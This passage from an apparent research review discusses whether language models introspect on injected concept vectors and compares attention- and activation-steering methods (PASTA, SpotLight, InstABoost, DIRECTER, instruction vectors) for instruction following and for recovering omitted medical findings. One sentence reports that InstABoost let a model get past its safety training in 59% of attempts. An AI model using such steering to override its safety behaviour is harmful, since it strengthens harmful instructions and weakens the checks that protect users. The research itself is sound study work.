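Singh and colleagues also object in principle that an answer isn't introspective just because it depends on the model's internal activations. Every answer does, including a judgment of whether a film review is positive, which nobody calls introspection. In their view, introspection requires a separate process that monitors the one producing the answer. They consider the circuit discovered by Macar and colleagues a useful step, but think ordinary anomaly detection could also explain it.

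Zou and colleagues reply that anomaly detection and introspection aren't mutually exclusive. Following Lindsey's criteria, they count a report as introspective if it is accurate, depends on the internal change, doesn't rely on text the model has already written, and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. They argue that the gate-off result shows the last condition is met, because the model can have location information and still not report it.

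The researchers also tested whether the models were just detecting anomalies in general. A general anomaly detector should respond to any large disturbance, so they injected random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors. The models located these 0 to 7% of the time and named a position about as often as in clean runs. In a separate control, the researchers left the activations alone and put the concept word itself, or a random word, in the list. Accuracy was between 1 and 11%, so an out-of-place word doesn't produce the effect.

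The random-vector result rules out a detector that responds to size alone, but the comparison isn't quite fair because Zou and colleagues selected concepts that were easy to locate and didn't filter the random vectors. A detector might also respond only to unusual patterns that correspond to something the model represents. Zou and colleagues didn't repeat the test with three options, so Singh and colleagues' main finding stands. The rest of the dispute is largely about how to define introspection, and the gate heads affect the answer under either definition.

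These experiments are more seriously limited as evidence about omissions, because they all inject vectors and ask the model to look for them. A collapsed lung in a radiology text is ordinary content, and a model given the narrow instruction isn't asked whether anything else is present. An answer that covers only the nodule is also incomplete rather than false, unlike a wrong "none". Zou and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether gate heads contribute to unprompted reports. The search method may carry over better than the heads do. A researcher could look for the 32 heads whose outputs, copied from an open run into a narrow one, most increase the chance that the model mentions the lung.

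### Turning up the attention to an instruction

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, a method meant to control how strongly a model follows an instruction. The user marks part of the prompt, such as the instruction. In selected heads, PASTA then multiplies the attention weights on everything else by a small number α, usually 0.01, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. If the instruction received 10% of a head's attention before, it now receives 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9), or about 92%.

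The researchers selected attention heads by steering each one alone on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and keeping those that ranked high on all of them. LLaMA-7B's average score was 73.5 with worked examples in the prompt and 95.5 with PASTA. The PASTA score was 85.9 when the researchers selected heads without using the task being tested, which is a fairer estimate for a new task.

The drawbacks were already visible in 2023. In one task, GPT-J had to give a person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format. With PASTA, it produced valid JSON 91.5% of the time but gave the right occupation only 18.6% of the time. With worked examples instead, the figures were 84.2% and 72.7%.

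*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) compares PASTA with two successors. SpotLight (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) sets a target for the instruction's share of attention. InstABoost, the paper's own method, adds a fixed bias B to the attention scores of the instruction's tokens, which multiplies their weights by eᴮ before rescaling. The last two columns of the table apply the paper's formulas to a head that gives the instruction 10% or 1% of its attention.

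| Method | Change to the attention scores | 10% becomes | 1% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA, α = 0.01 | Adds log α to all other tokens, in selected heads | 92% | 50% |
| SpotLight, target 30% | Adds log(target / current share) to instruction tokens | 25% | 23% |
| InstABoost, eᴮ = 3 | Adds B to instruction tokens | 25% | 3% |

SpotLight and InstABoost treat the first head identically, but SpotLight makes the second one attend to the instruction 23 times as much. A head that normally gives the instruction 1% of its attention may be processing the user's text, and diverting that attention could explain why SpotLight tends to make the model neglect the question. In one example, Llama 3 8B was told to sound sad and asked how it defines art. Under strong SpotLight steering, it wrote about being sad and never defined art.

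Across tasks that asked for a particular emotion, the instruction alone succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 82% for PASTA, 88% for InstABoost and 93% for SpotLight. None of the three methods beat the instruction alone on factual questions or on avoiding toxic text. InstABoost also got the model past its safety training in 59% of attempts, while the instruction alone never did, so a method that strengthens instructions also strengthens harmful ones.

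Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, measured the downside of steering most directly. They gave Llama 3.1 8B math problems with instructions about answer format, and scored the format and the solution separately.

| Method | Right format | Right solution |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 98.9% | 87.1% |
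| PASTA, standard settings | 99.2% | 48.1% |
| PASTA, tuned | 98.9% | 62.7% |
| SpotLight, standard settings | 98.8% | 38.0% |
| SpotLight, tuned | 95.4% | 78.7% |
| DIRECTER | 99.1% | 86.9% |

DIRECTER is Kang and Kim's own method. It multiplies the instruction's keys by 100 and then checks whether the unsteered model would have found the new choice of token plausible:

p(steered choice) ≥ 0.5 × p(original choice)

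Both probabilities come from the unsteered model. If the check fails, DIRECTER steers half as many layers and tries again, and if no version passes, it keeps the original choice. A language model grading the text on a five-point scale gave DIRECTER 4.40, compared with 4.39 without steering, 4.33 for tuned SpotLight and 4.24 for tuned PASTA. Worked examples matched DIRECTER on the mathematics problems but averaged 71.2 across all the benchmarks, compared with 76.5 for DIRECTER.

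The same methods can highlight content instead of an instruction. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, change the keys of highlighted tokens before the model computes attention:

k′ = k + gPk

Here g sets the strength, and P keeps only the part of the key that lies along certain directions. These directions come from comparing the keys of the same words when a question makes them relevant and when it doesn't. In some heads of a small Qwen3 model, the keys moved in a consistent direction as the words became relevant. This fits Lindsey's suggestion that a token's keys store how much attention it deserves.

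Li and colleagues tested the method on prompts with 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer. Models usually do worst when that passage is in the middle. Highlighting the middle passages made models do well in those positions, whereas PASTA generally lowered accuracy. The method added 0.03 seconds per prompt, compared with 1.03 for PASTA.

### Adding an instruction as a vector

An instruction can also be added to the residual stream without appearing in the prompt. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, ran many requests with and without an instruction such as "Provide the answer in JSON format". They averaged the difference at the last token:

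v = average of (x⁺ − x)

u = v / ‖v‖

x′ becomes x′ + (z̄ − x′ · u)u

Here x⁺ and x are the activations with and without the instruction, x′ is the activation in a new run, and z̄ is the average amount of u in runs that contain the instruction. If z̄ is 8, the method adds 5 to a run that has 3 and nothing to a run that already has 8. Function vectors also carry a task into a new prompt, but they come from the outputs of selected attention heads, whereas these vectors come from the whole residual stream.

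Stolfo and colleagues tested formatting instructions on four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. When the prompt contained no instruction, the models followed the required format by accident about 10% of the time. Adding a steering vector raised this to about 30%. With a written instruction and no steering, the models followed the format 60 to 90% of the time, and adding the vector noticeably helped two of the four. The vector therefore reproduces part of an instruction's effect, but is much weaker than the written instruction.

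Pushing harder can degrade the text. In Guardieiro and colleagues' tests, a vector for sadness produced fluent text at a strength of 0.4 but a loop of phrases about grief and loss at 0.6. The formula above limits this risk by never pushing past the usual amount. A single vector for a whole instruction is also a coarse tool, and *SAIF* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to study what such vectors contain.

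Heo and colleagues address a related question in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, which Long and colleagues cite. A direction in the model's activations that predicted whether it would comply could be used to warn a user about a missing format. It would help less with omissions, because a model that closely follows the instruction "write only about the nodule" will leave out the collapsed lung.

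### Bringing back a missing finding

None of these experiments tried to use steering alone to make a model report a finding that it had omitted and the task hadn't asked for. Li and colleagues recovered answers that models had missed, but the prompt asked for those answers and the researchers marked the region to search. Macar and colleagues turned denials into correct reports, but those reports were about vectors that the researchers had injected. J-space swaps also change what a model says, but the researchers choose the new concept. A second model can recover omitted findings from the text, but this provides no evidence about the first model's activations.

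Most attention steering would probably make the model more likely to omit the collapsed lung. Boosting "Provide a detailed work-up of the nodule" takes attention away from the rest of the text, including the mention of the lung. Suppose a head gives the instruction 20% of its attention and the collapsed lung 5%. If InstABoost multiplies the instruction's weight by ten, the lung's share falls to 0.05 / (2 + 0.8), or 1.8%. A negative bias on the instruction would raise the lung's share. If the model then reported the collapsed lung, the instruction had probably been drawing attention away from it.

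A better test could be based on Stolfo and colleagues' method. A researcher would first need an open-weight model that omits findings as Shin's commercial models did. Using texts with many different dangerous findings, they could subtract the model's average activation under the narrow instruction from its average under the open one. They could then add the resulting vector to the model's activations as it processed new texts under the narrow instruction. The vector would be the same for every text, so it couldn't carry information about whether a particular patient had a collapsed lung or some other emergency. If the model named the right finding each time, and none in texts that had none, the content of its reports must have come from the texts.

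The vector might still work by making the model attend to the text again, rather than by making it report information already present at the answering position. Blocking attention from the answer to the words that state the finding would help distinguish these possibilities. If the steered model still named the collapsed lung, the information had already moved beyond those words, though perhaps only to the next full stop.
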